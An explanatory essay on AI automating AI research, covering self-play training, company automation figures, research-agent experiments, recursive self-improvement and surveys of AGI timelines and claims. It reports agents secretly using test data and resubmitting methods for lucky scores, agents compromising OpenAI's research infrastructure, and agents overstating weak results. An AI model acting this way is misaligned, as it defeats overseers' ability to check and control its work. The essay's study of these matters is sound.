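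The model practised only on code, but it also got better at mathematics. Average maths scores rose by 10.9 points for a general model with seven billion weights and by 15.2 points for a version already specialized in code. Models other researchers had trained on expert-chosen programming problems gained only 0.65 points on average. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points for a coding model with three billion weights to 10.2 for one with seven billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

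"Zero data" applies only to this last stage of training. The starting models had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code, and this earlier training seems to have affected the results. The specialized coding model began 3.6 points behind the general one in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. People also chose the programming language, the three kinds of problem and the reward formula. All these models were small and dated from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what the method would do for today's largest models.

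*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) went further by removing the software that checks the answers. One copy of a model sets maths problems, another copy solves each one several times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. A model with four billion weights gained about 6.5 points on maths tests. But as the problems became harder over three rounds, the share of these most common answers that were actually correct fell from about 79% to 63%. If this decline continued, the model would train on more and more of its own mistakes.

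The main difficulty with self-play outside games, mathematics and code is judging the results. If a model practises writing letters for a tenant who needs a boiler fixed, a developer could have a second model score them. But the first model would learn to write letters that score well, which may not be the ones that persuade a landlord. A better test is whether the landlord fixes the boiler, but that result takes weeks to arrive, and the landlord might have fixed it anyway.

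### Learning from the world or from other models

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people know, and that useful human data is running out. They expect future agents to learn mostly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurements of the world. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written and then generated about 100 million more.

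In another example, a user asks an agent to improve their fitness, and the agent learns from the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. Silver and Sutton accept that such measurements could mislead the agent, and suggest using the user's feedback to adjust which ones count. Their proposal would replace much of the human data in training, but people would still control the goal.

The argument is convincing for mathematics, where AlphaProof could attempt millions of proofs and a program could check each one. It is less convincing for fitness, and even less so for work such as running a company, where a single trial can take years and nobody can undo it. Simulations would help only if they were accurate about what matters.

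Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a series of small language models, each on the unchecked output of the one before. Unusual content disappeared first, and the text eventually became nonsense. A ninth-generation model responded to a passage about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

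Training on machine-made data doesn't always ruin a model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that models avoided the collapse when each generation kept the original human text and added the new text to it. Developers have no reason to throw the human text away. Filtering helps too. When the Absolute Zero Reasoner practises on its own problems, running the code shows whether its answers were right, which is information the model didn't already have.

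### How much of the research AI does

Even if machines supplied all the data and feedback, somebody would still have to decide what to train and how. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of this work Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no person in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

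Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the earlier figure as 1% in March. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

OpenAI made a similar claim the same month, announcing that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or release a system.

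Every figure in the table is self-reported. The ones that neither Mint nor OpenAI published come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

| Company | Measure | Result | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | New code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | More than 80% | Company records |
| Anthropic | How much faster Claude made a small model's training code run | About 52 times, against 4 times for a skilled person in four to eight hours | A timed test |
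| Anthropic | Researchers' output with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | About 4 times | The median of 130 employees' own estimates |
| Anthropic | AI research and development that Claude "leads", August 2026 | 26% | Anthropic's own models, from internal records |
| OpenAI | Agents' running time for each workday of human labour | 3.1 workdays | Company records |
| OpenAI | Successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in which a person intervened | Over half | An AI classifier |

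The 52-fold speed-up is the most convincing of these results because it comes from timing the code. But Anthropic had fixed the goal and the correctness checks in advance, so Claude only had to search for faster code. The fourfold increase in output is much less reliable because it comes from a survey. Anthropic itself expects the true gain was somewhat lower, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* refers to METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

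The 26% is hard to interpret. Anthropic derived it from Slack messages and other documents that outsiders can't examine, and a model may be too generous when it rates work by models. The figure also measures Claude's share of the work, not how much it contributed to the research's success. If Claude ran a hundred routine experiments and a person decided which one to build on, the person's decision could easily matter more. In OpenAI's data, high-level planning makes up very little of what its agents write, but plans are usually short, so this understates how much planning the agents do.

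Over half of OpenAI's successful longer tasks needed at least one human intervention, which is a high proportion for tasks that a person could finish in a day. This figure doesn't measure how much each intervention contributed, since typing "use the other dataset" and rewriting the whole analysis would both count as interventions.

Anthropic also tested research judgement more directly. It found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from five months earlier. This improvement is more informative than the 64% itself, which doesn't show that the model usually has better judgement than a researcher,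 because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong.

### Good engineering and rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions with no score to improve. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not made public. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and further credit for experiments. The agent could use the web, but the answer was not available there. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

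The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with scores of two and one out of six. The agents had understood the questions and proposed directions much like the original authors'. But they tested these ideas on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, and presented weak negative results as real findings.

The agents also managed the project badly. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. Each finished early with more than half of its budget for model calls unspent. The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, but the reviewers never accepted one. These reviewers spotted many of the problems that the human authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing results. So at least some of the failure came from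 how the agents handled criticism, and more feedback of the same kind might not have helped.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. They might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the original harness is less likely to explain them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since released stronger models, which may do better.

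Agents do much better when people give them a score to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with whatever they say, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train it out of a small model. The agents could see each other's results, and each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate program rejected any method that made the small model noticeably less capable.

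The best methods reduced all ten behaviours. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 did the same kind of training on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the trained model scored close to the released model on these ten behaviours, though not necessarily on anything else.

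For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours that people had tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favoured the agents. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it also benefited from luck. In a fairer comparison, agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction. For this kind of problem, people's ideas about methods seem to add little.

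People's choice of tests contributed a lot to the results. The agents had to improve on three to five tests for each behaviour, and when they optimized for only one, the improvement didn't carry over to others. People also designed the controls that caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and others secretly used test data.

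Difficulty probably doesn't explain most of the difference between these results and the rejected papers. Chen and colleagues had already decided what success meant and how to measure it, which is largely what the agents in the other experiment got wrong. An earlier Anthropic project on whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one fits the same pattern. Agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, compared with 23% for two researchers in about a week. Anthropic says that people chose the problem and the scoring, and that the method didn't transfer cleanly to its full-sized models.

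*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns about what could happen when nobody can write a reliable test. Some AI safety research involves vague questions that people find hard to judge. If this research were automated, it could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident in a system that wasn't safe. This is a good reason to keep people involved in such research, though their involvement may not be enough.

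Anthropic argues that choosing problems matters less than some people think, because progress in AI rarely comes from flashes of insight. It says most of the work is scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. It adds that even if Claude never acquired good research judgement, each person could direct far more work. This seems right about the speed of research, but Claude would still depend on people to choose the direction, and their choices would matter more as the volume of results grew.

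### Whether AI progress can sustain itself

Recursive self-improvement means AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build better AI still. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Anthropic now uses the term for a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says this hasn't happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the process could run through an organization of agents, people, automatic tests and computers, and needn't involve one program rewriting itself. The improvements from one round have to increase the capacity to make the next. A company where AI does more of the work each month doesn't necessarily meet that condition.

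Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, replace the term with something they can measure. They define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one in which AI is enough to make AI progress speed up while other inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training, stay constant. This happens when

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

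- $g_A / g_R$ is how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives 1.
- $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable.
- $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. They estimate 6.5, with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On this estimate, algorithms that need half as much computing power add about 4.5 points to a model's score.

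The condition therefore holds if each extra point on the index increases research effort by at least 15%. At 15%, each point adds enough research effort to gain roughly another point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually raised researchers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI saved engineers any time. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain averages 9% per point. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a one-point gain from outside the loop, such as from a larger computer, would then eventually grow to about 2.3 points, so AI would be speeding up its own development a great deal, but not enough to sustain the acceleration.

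The 9% figure could be too high, because it rests on the survey that Anthropic thinks overstated the gain, and because researchers' productivity is only one part of research effort. If the true gain was twofold, the figure would be about 4%. It could also be too low for recent progress, because it is an average and the effect has probably grown. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the most recent eight points, the figure for those points would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

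Such an acceleration could also stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the computing cost, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times cheaper would cut the total cost by 45%, and making it free would cut it by only 50%. Progress would surge and then slow until someone improved the other process. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI may get much better at tasks with quick automatic checks, such as speeding up code, while improving more slowly at messier work. Models could then become superhuman at programming but still be mediocre at running a shop.

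Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration, because a company's research could slow as good ideas became harder to find, even if agents did all of it. A company could also meet the condition for acceleration while the same few hundred people chose every project, since the definition holds human labour constant. Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is therefore not evidence that AI can develop without people.

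People would also still have to provide the computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. More ideas from AI would increase the demand for such experiments, and agents can't yet build the power stations and chip factories the experiments need. Communities can also refuse to host data centres. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026.

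Companies can withhold permission too. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also temporarily shut down a service used for training, because agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August, it restricted work on its Astra models because they might have dangerous hacking skills, and the chips assigned to these models in the training work it analysed fell by 59% in a week. People could still stop research on a particular model within days, but in this case most of the capacity moved to other models, so the total hardly changed.

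## What surveys and public claims show about whether AGI is here

People who work in AI disagree about whether AGI already exists. In September 2026, OpenAI's president said he thought it did. In a survey published the same month, AI researchers estimated a 50% chance that a machine meeting a more demanding standard would exist by 2042. Some of the disagreement is about what models can do, but much of it comes from using different definitions.

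### One survey with two dates

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks when "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that "can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", will be possible, assuming that science continues without major disruption. It asks separately about the "full automation of labor", when people could build machines that carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

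The newest survey results came out in September 2026, but researchers had answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at any of five leading conferences or in one journal. About 10% responded, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The table gives the years by which researchers saw a 50% chance of reaching each milestone. The first two dates for full automation come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods.

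| When researchers answered | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The two columns are inconsistent. A job is a set of tasks, so if a machine can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it can presumably do every job. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but researchers predict it 56 years later.

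Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and the way the questions were asked may contribute. According to the review of forecasting methods, full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. That would explain a delay, but AI Impacts asks only whether people could build the machines, not whether employers would use them. Some respondents may have misread the question, and others may have thought of particular jobs, such as nursing, that are hard to picture without a person.

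The headline year also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Suppose one researcher gives a 50% chance by 2030, another by 2040 and a third by 2150. The middle answer is 2040, but the average is 2073. Such choices make comparisons between different surveys risky, though they matter less when comparing rounds of the same survey.

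The AI Impacts survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences it used. The answers also predate every model released in 2025 and 2026. Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 to 2042, so researchers might well give an earlier date today.

### Other forecasters and other definitions

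The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from 20 April to 11 May. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation" on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

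The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050.

This condition makes the date look earlier than it is. With a 20% chance of no AGI this century, the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Experts put the conditional probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional date would be somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.)

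Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two questions about general AI. The "weakly general AI" question requires one system to pass several specified tests, such as a school mathematics exam. The "first general AI system" question is harder and includes a physical task, assembling a model car.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Who answered, and when | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | AI that does every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than people | Published AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
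| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Machines that could do any occupation better and more cheaply | Published AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional at most non-physical work | AI experts, April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
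| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes several set tests | Users of the site, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system that passes harder tests, including a physical one | Users of the site, July 2026 | October 2032 |

The effect of the definition is clearest where similar people answered two questions. On Metaculus, the harder definition adds just over four years to the forecast. In AI Impacts' survey, changing "task" to "occupation" adds 56 years, although greater difficulty can't explain that gap. Who answered made little difference when the definition stayed the same, since the institute's experts and superforecasters were only three years apart.

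The institute's experts gave a later date than AI Impacts' researchers, even though the institute's version of AGI is easier to reach. It leaves out physical work, lets the system fail at one task in ten and allows it to cost more than a person. The difference in dates must therefore come from who answered or from how the institute asked. For example, economists may expect slower progress than AI researchers do, and a panel might take years to agree that AGI exists.

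Predictions about what a panel will conclude are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report on an earlier survey after readers found an error involving a question of this type. A footnote in its article on the spring survey describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, so people who quote the 2050 date may attach it to the wrong definition.

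At least one of the same panel's short-term forecasts was too cautious. Experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tests would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Naam's figure for the same model was about four hours. This suggests that experts underestimate progress on tidy software tasks, but it is weaker evidence that their 2050 forecast is too late, because their definition covers every non-physical occupation.

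80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of forecasters and finds that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seems especially reliable. It concludes that the forecasts neither establish nor rule out that AGI will arrive soon. That seems right, since changing a single word in the question can change the answer considerably.

The forecasts also barely address independence from people. "Unaided" in AI Impacts' definition rules out help during a task, but a person could still choose the task. The institute's AGI could do an accountant's job and still need a person to assign the work. The review of forecasting methods adopts a definition based on task performance "rather than autonomous goal-pursuit". The dates 2042 and 2050 are therefore not forecasts of when a superintelligence that needs no human input will arrive.

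### Researchers who think AGI already exists

The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, a month after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 23 of them (22.3%) said AGI already existed. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for.

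Another 24.3% expected AGI within two years and 19.4% within three to five. The median answer was therefore about 2029 to 2031, more than a decade before AI Impacts' date. But Cybernews asked about "a wide range" of tasks instead of every task, and it surveyed different people almost two years later. Nobody can tell from these results how much each difference contributed to the gap.

The sample is also small. Even if Cybernews had picked researchers at random, the 22.3% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and people who volunteer for an online survey may not be typical. The survey is still decent evidence that a sizeable minority of researchers are willing to call today's systems AGI under an easy definition.

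More of the researchers, 26.2%, said recursive self-improvement already existed. Cybernews described this as a system contributing to a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with reduced human involvement. Because that description doesn't require full autonomy, the result doesn't contradict Anthropic, which says recursive self-improvement hasn't happened.

About 6% also said that superintelligence existed, but that was only six people, too few to support any conclusion about researchers in general. Cybernews defined superintelligence as a system far beyond the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields, whereas Bostrom's definition requires virtually all fields. Given their failures in shops and research projects, today's models do not seem to meet even the weaker definition.

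An older survey is often cited on the other side. It was part of a project by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, which brought together 24 experienced researchers between summer 2024 and spring 2025 to examine the future of the field. According to The Decoder, the researchers identified weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning and memory of specific events. The project surveyed 475 people, and 76% thought that adding computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI, zohaibahd reports in *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute*.

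In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% of respondents thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. The difference between the AAAI survey's 76% and this 52.4% doesn't establish a trend, because a researcher could believe both that larger models alone won't produce AGI and that ordinary improvements in training and memory will. The AAAI result is also about the methods of early 2025, and developers have since changed the methods as well as the scale.

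AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute and Cybernews all gave respondents a definition, so their results don't show what researchers themselves mean by "AGI". A survey that asked researchers to rate the same few systems without giving them a definition would be more informative about that.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. AGI Society reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived".

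Brockman's claims around the launch varied in strength. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that when reporters asked whether Astra marked the arrival of AGI, he answered, "I think it might be about this model". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Gizmodo quotes him as expecting that in a couple of years people will date the creation of AGI to "about this time". The last two are closer to predictions about how people will use the term "AGI" than to claims about what Astra can do.

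AGI Society points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Brockman left it to others to decide whether Astra qualified. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which is too vague to check. Fortune (2026) cites an older definition, under which AGI could do all economically valuable work at least as well as people. OpenAI's charter specifies only "most" such work but also requires high autonomy.

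Brockman's claim looks weak under the charter's definition, because OpenAI's records from the same period show that people intervened in over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour research tasks. The claim is easy to accept under the broad definition that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig used in 2023, but GPT-4 already met that definition, so Astra's launch did not mark the arrival of AGI.

Brockman also told Stratechery that human judgement, oversight and control were critical to maintain, "and to maintain forever", so the claim was not that AI had become independent of people. He most emphasized Astra's ability to operate ordinary software through the screen, keyboard and mouse, which lets it use programs that have no special connection for AI. In OpenAI's demonstration, Astra formatted a contract, built a game and booked a tennis court. An agent with this ability needs less help during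 a task, but a person still has to supply the goal.

OpenAI's leaders differed on how close AGI was, despite having access to the same unreleased models. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and "very poorly defined", while suggesting that it was "sort of" here or at least close, according to Information Age. ZN.UA's *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ* reports that he also thought the company could have an AGI-level system internally by the end of 2026.

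### Which tests Astra had taken

In the Stratechery interview, Brockman praised Alan Turing for replacing the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test that people could run. On 10 September, AGI Society tried a similar approach to the new claims, comparing Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. It found no generally accepted test for AGI.

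| Proposed test | What it requires | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games without instructions | ARC Prize ran it |
| FrontierMath, OSWorld 2.0 and similar benchmarks | Hard mathematics, computer use and other work | OpenAI reported scores |
| Turing's imitation game | Conversing as a person would | Only results from earlier GPT models |
| The Lovelace Test | Creating something the designers can't account for through the design | Only results from earlier GPT models |
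| Wozniak's Coffee Test | Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen | Astra would need a robot body |

Astra's near-perfect result in one ARC-AGI-3 harness is probably the best evidence for Brockman's claim, because the games measure learning and an outside group ran them. But ARC Prize warns against treating even a full score as proof of AGI. An expert quoted by Information Age argues more broadly that a high score can't by itself show that a system belongs to "a fundamentally different category of intelligence". That is a good objection to Huang's statement that AGI has "arrived", but a weaker one to definitions such as Morris and colleagues', under which AGI is a matter of degree.

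An LLM might pass the Lovelace Test without doing anything impressive, because its developers can't trace most of what it writes back to anything they designed.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about LLMs, answered Huang with a test of his own. He and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, had proposed ten tasks as part of a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. In brief, the tasks are:

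- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies without making things up
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
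- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check

Astra's published results cover only parts of this list. ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the video games, but its grid puzzles are much simpler than most commercial games. The last task requires a system that can handle any proof it gets. According to AGI Society, OpenAI used Astra to convert and verify its proposed solution to the problem about fluid flow, but OpenAI chose that proof.

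The system must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human involvement. Passing requires eight tasks and only the other seven lack this condition, so a system must do at least one of the three hardest tasks almost alone. Unlike most academic definitions of AGI, this test therefore requires autonomy as well as ability.

That makes it a useful test for a system that is supposed to replace the best people in many fields, but too strict a test of whether a machine matches an ordinary adult, because hardly anyone could do eight of the ten. Astra's failure to reach eight would count against Huang's claim only if he meant AGI in the stricter sense, and he didn't say which sense he meant.

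### Money and the AGI clause

For several years, the term "AGI" had a legal meaning for OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor. Microsoft's original licence covered only technology developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. A declaration could therefore have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's most valuable models. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration, and Microsoft secured rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI came first. Some payments and research rights still depended on the panel's decision.

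The companies changed the terms again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but The Decoder reports that the AGI clause is gone.

Brockman made his claim just over four months later, so it seems to have had no effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft. A year earlier, the same claim from OpenAI's president might have started a dispute between the companies. The change removes one reason to suspect the claim, and may also have made him freer to say what he already thought.

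Both men still had a commercial interest in the claim. OpenAI was launching a product, and Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia specializes in, and Brockman calls Nvidia OpenAI's preferred partner for computing. The AI researcher Kristian Kersting criticized the industry on these grounds in Fortune (2025), saying companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". This commercial interest is a good reason to want evidence from people who don't profit from the answer, but it doesn't show that the claims are false.

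### "AGI 2027"

On 8 October, the investor Nathan Benaich published the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review that ends with nine predictions for the next 12 months. The last is "AGI 2027", which the report does not define. In November, Lee (2026) asked in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* how anyone would grade that prediction.

The report has a better record than most of checking its own predictions. It rated two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. Its rule requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, but the rule can't be applied to a prediction that has no conditions. Lee contrasts it with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that predicts when AI will be able to take over the coding at an AI company. That milestone is narrower, but people could check it against the company's work.

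If Benaich marks "AGI 2027" as correct next autumn, his verdict will be evidence of his opinion and how he uses the term, as are the verdicts of Brockman and the 23 researchers in the Cybernews survey. Finding out what the systems of 2027 can do, and how much help they still need, will require giving them work and checking the results.
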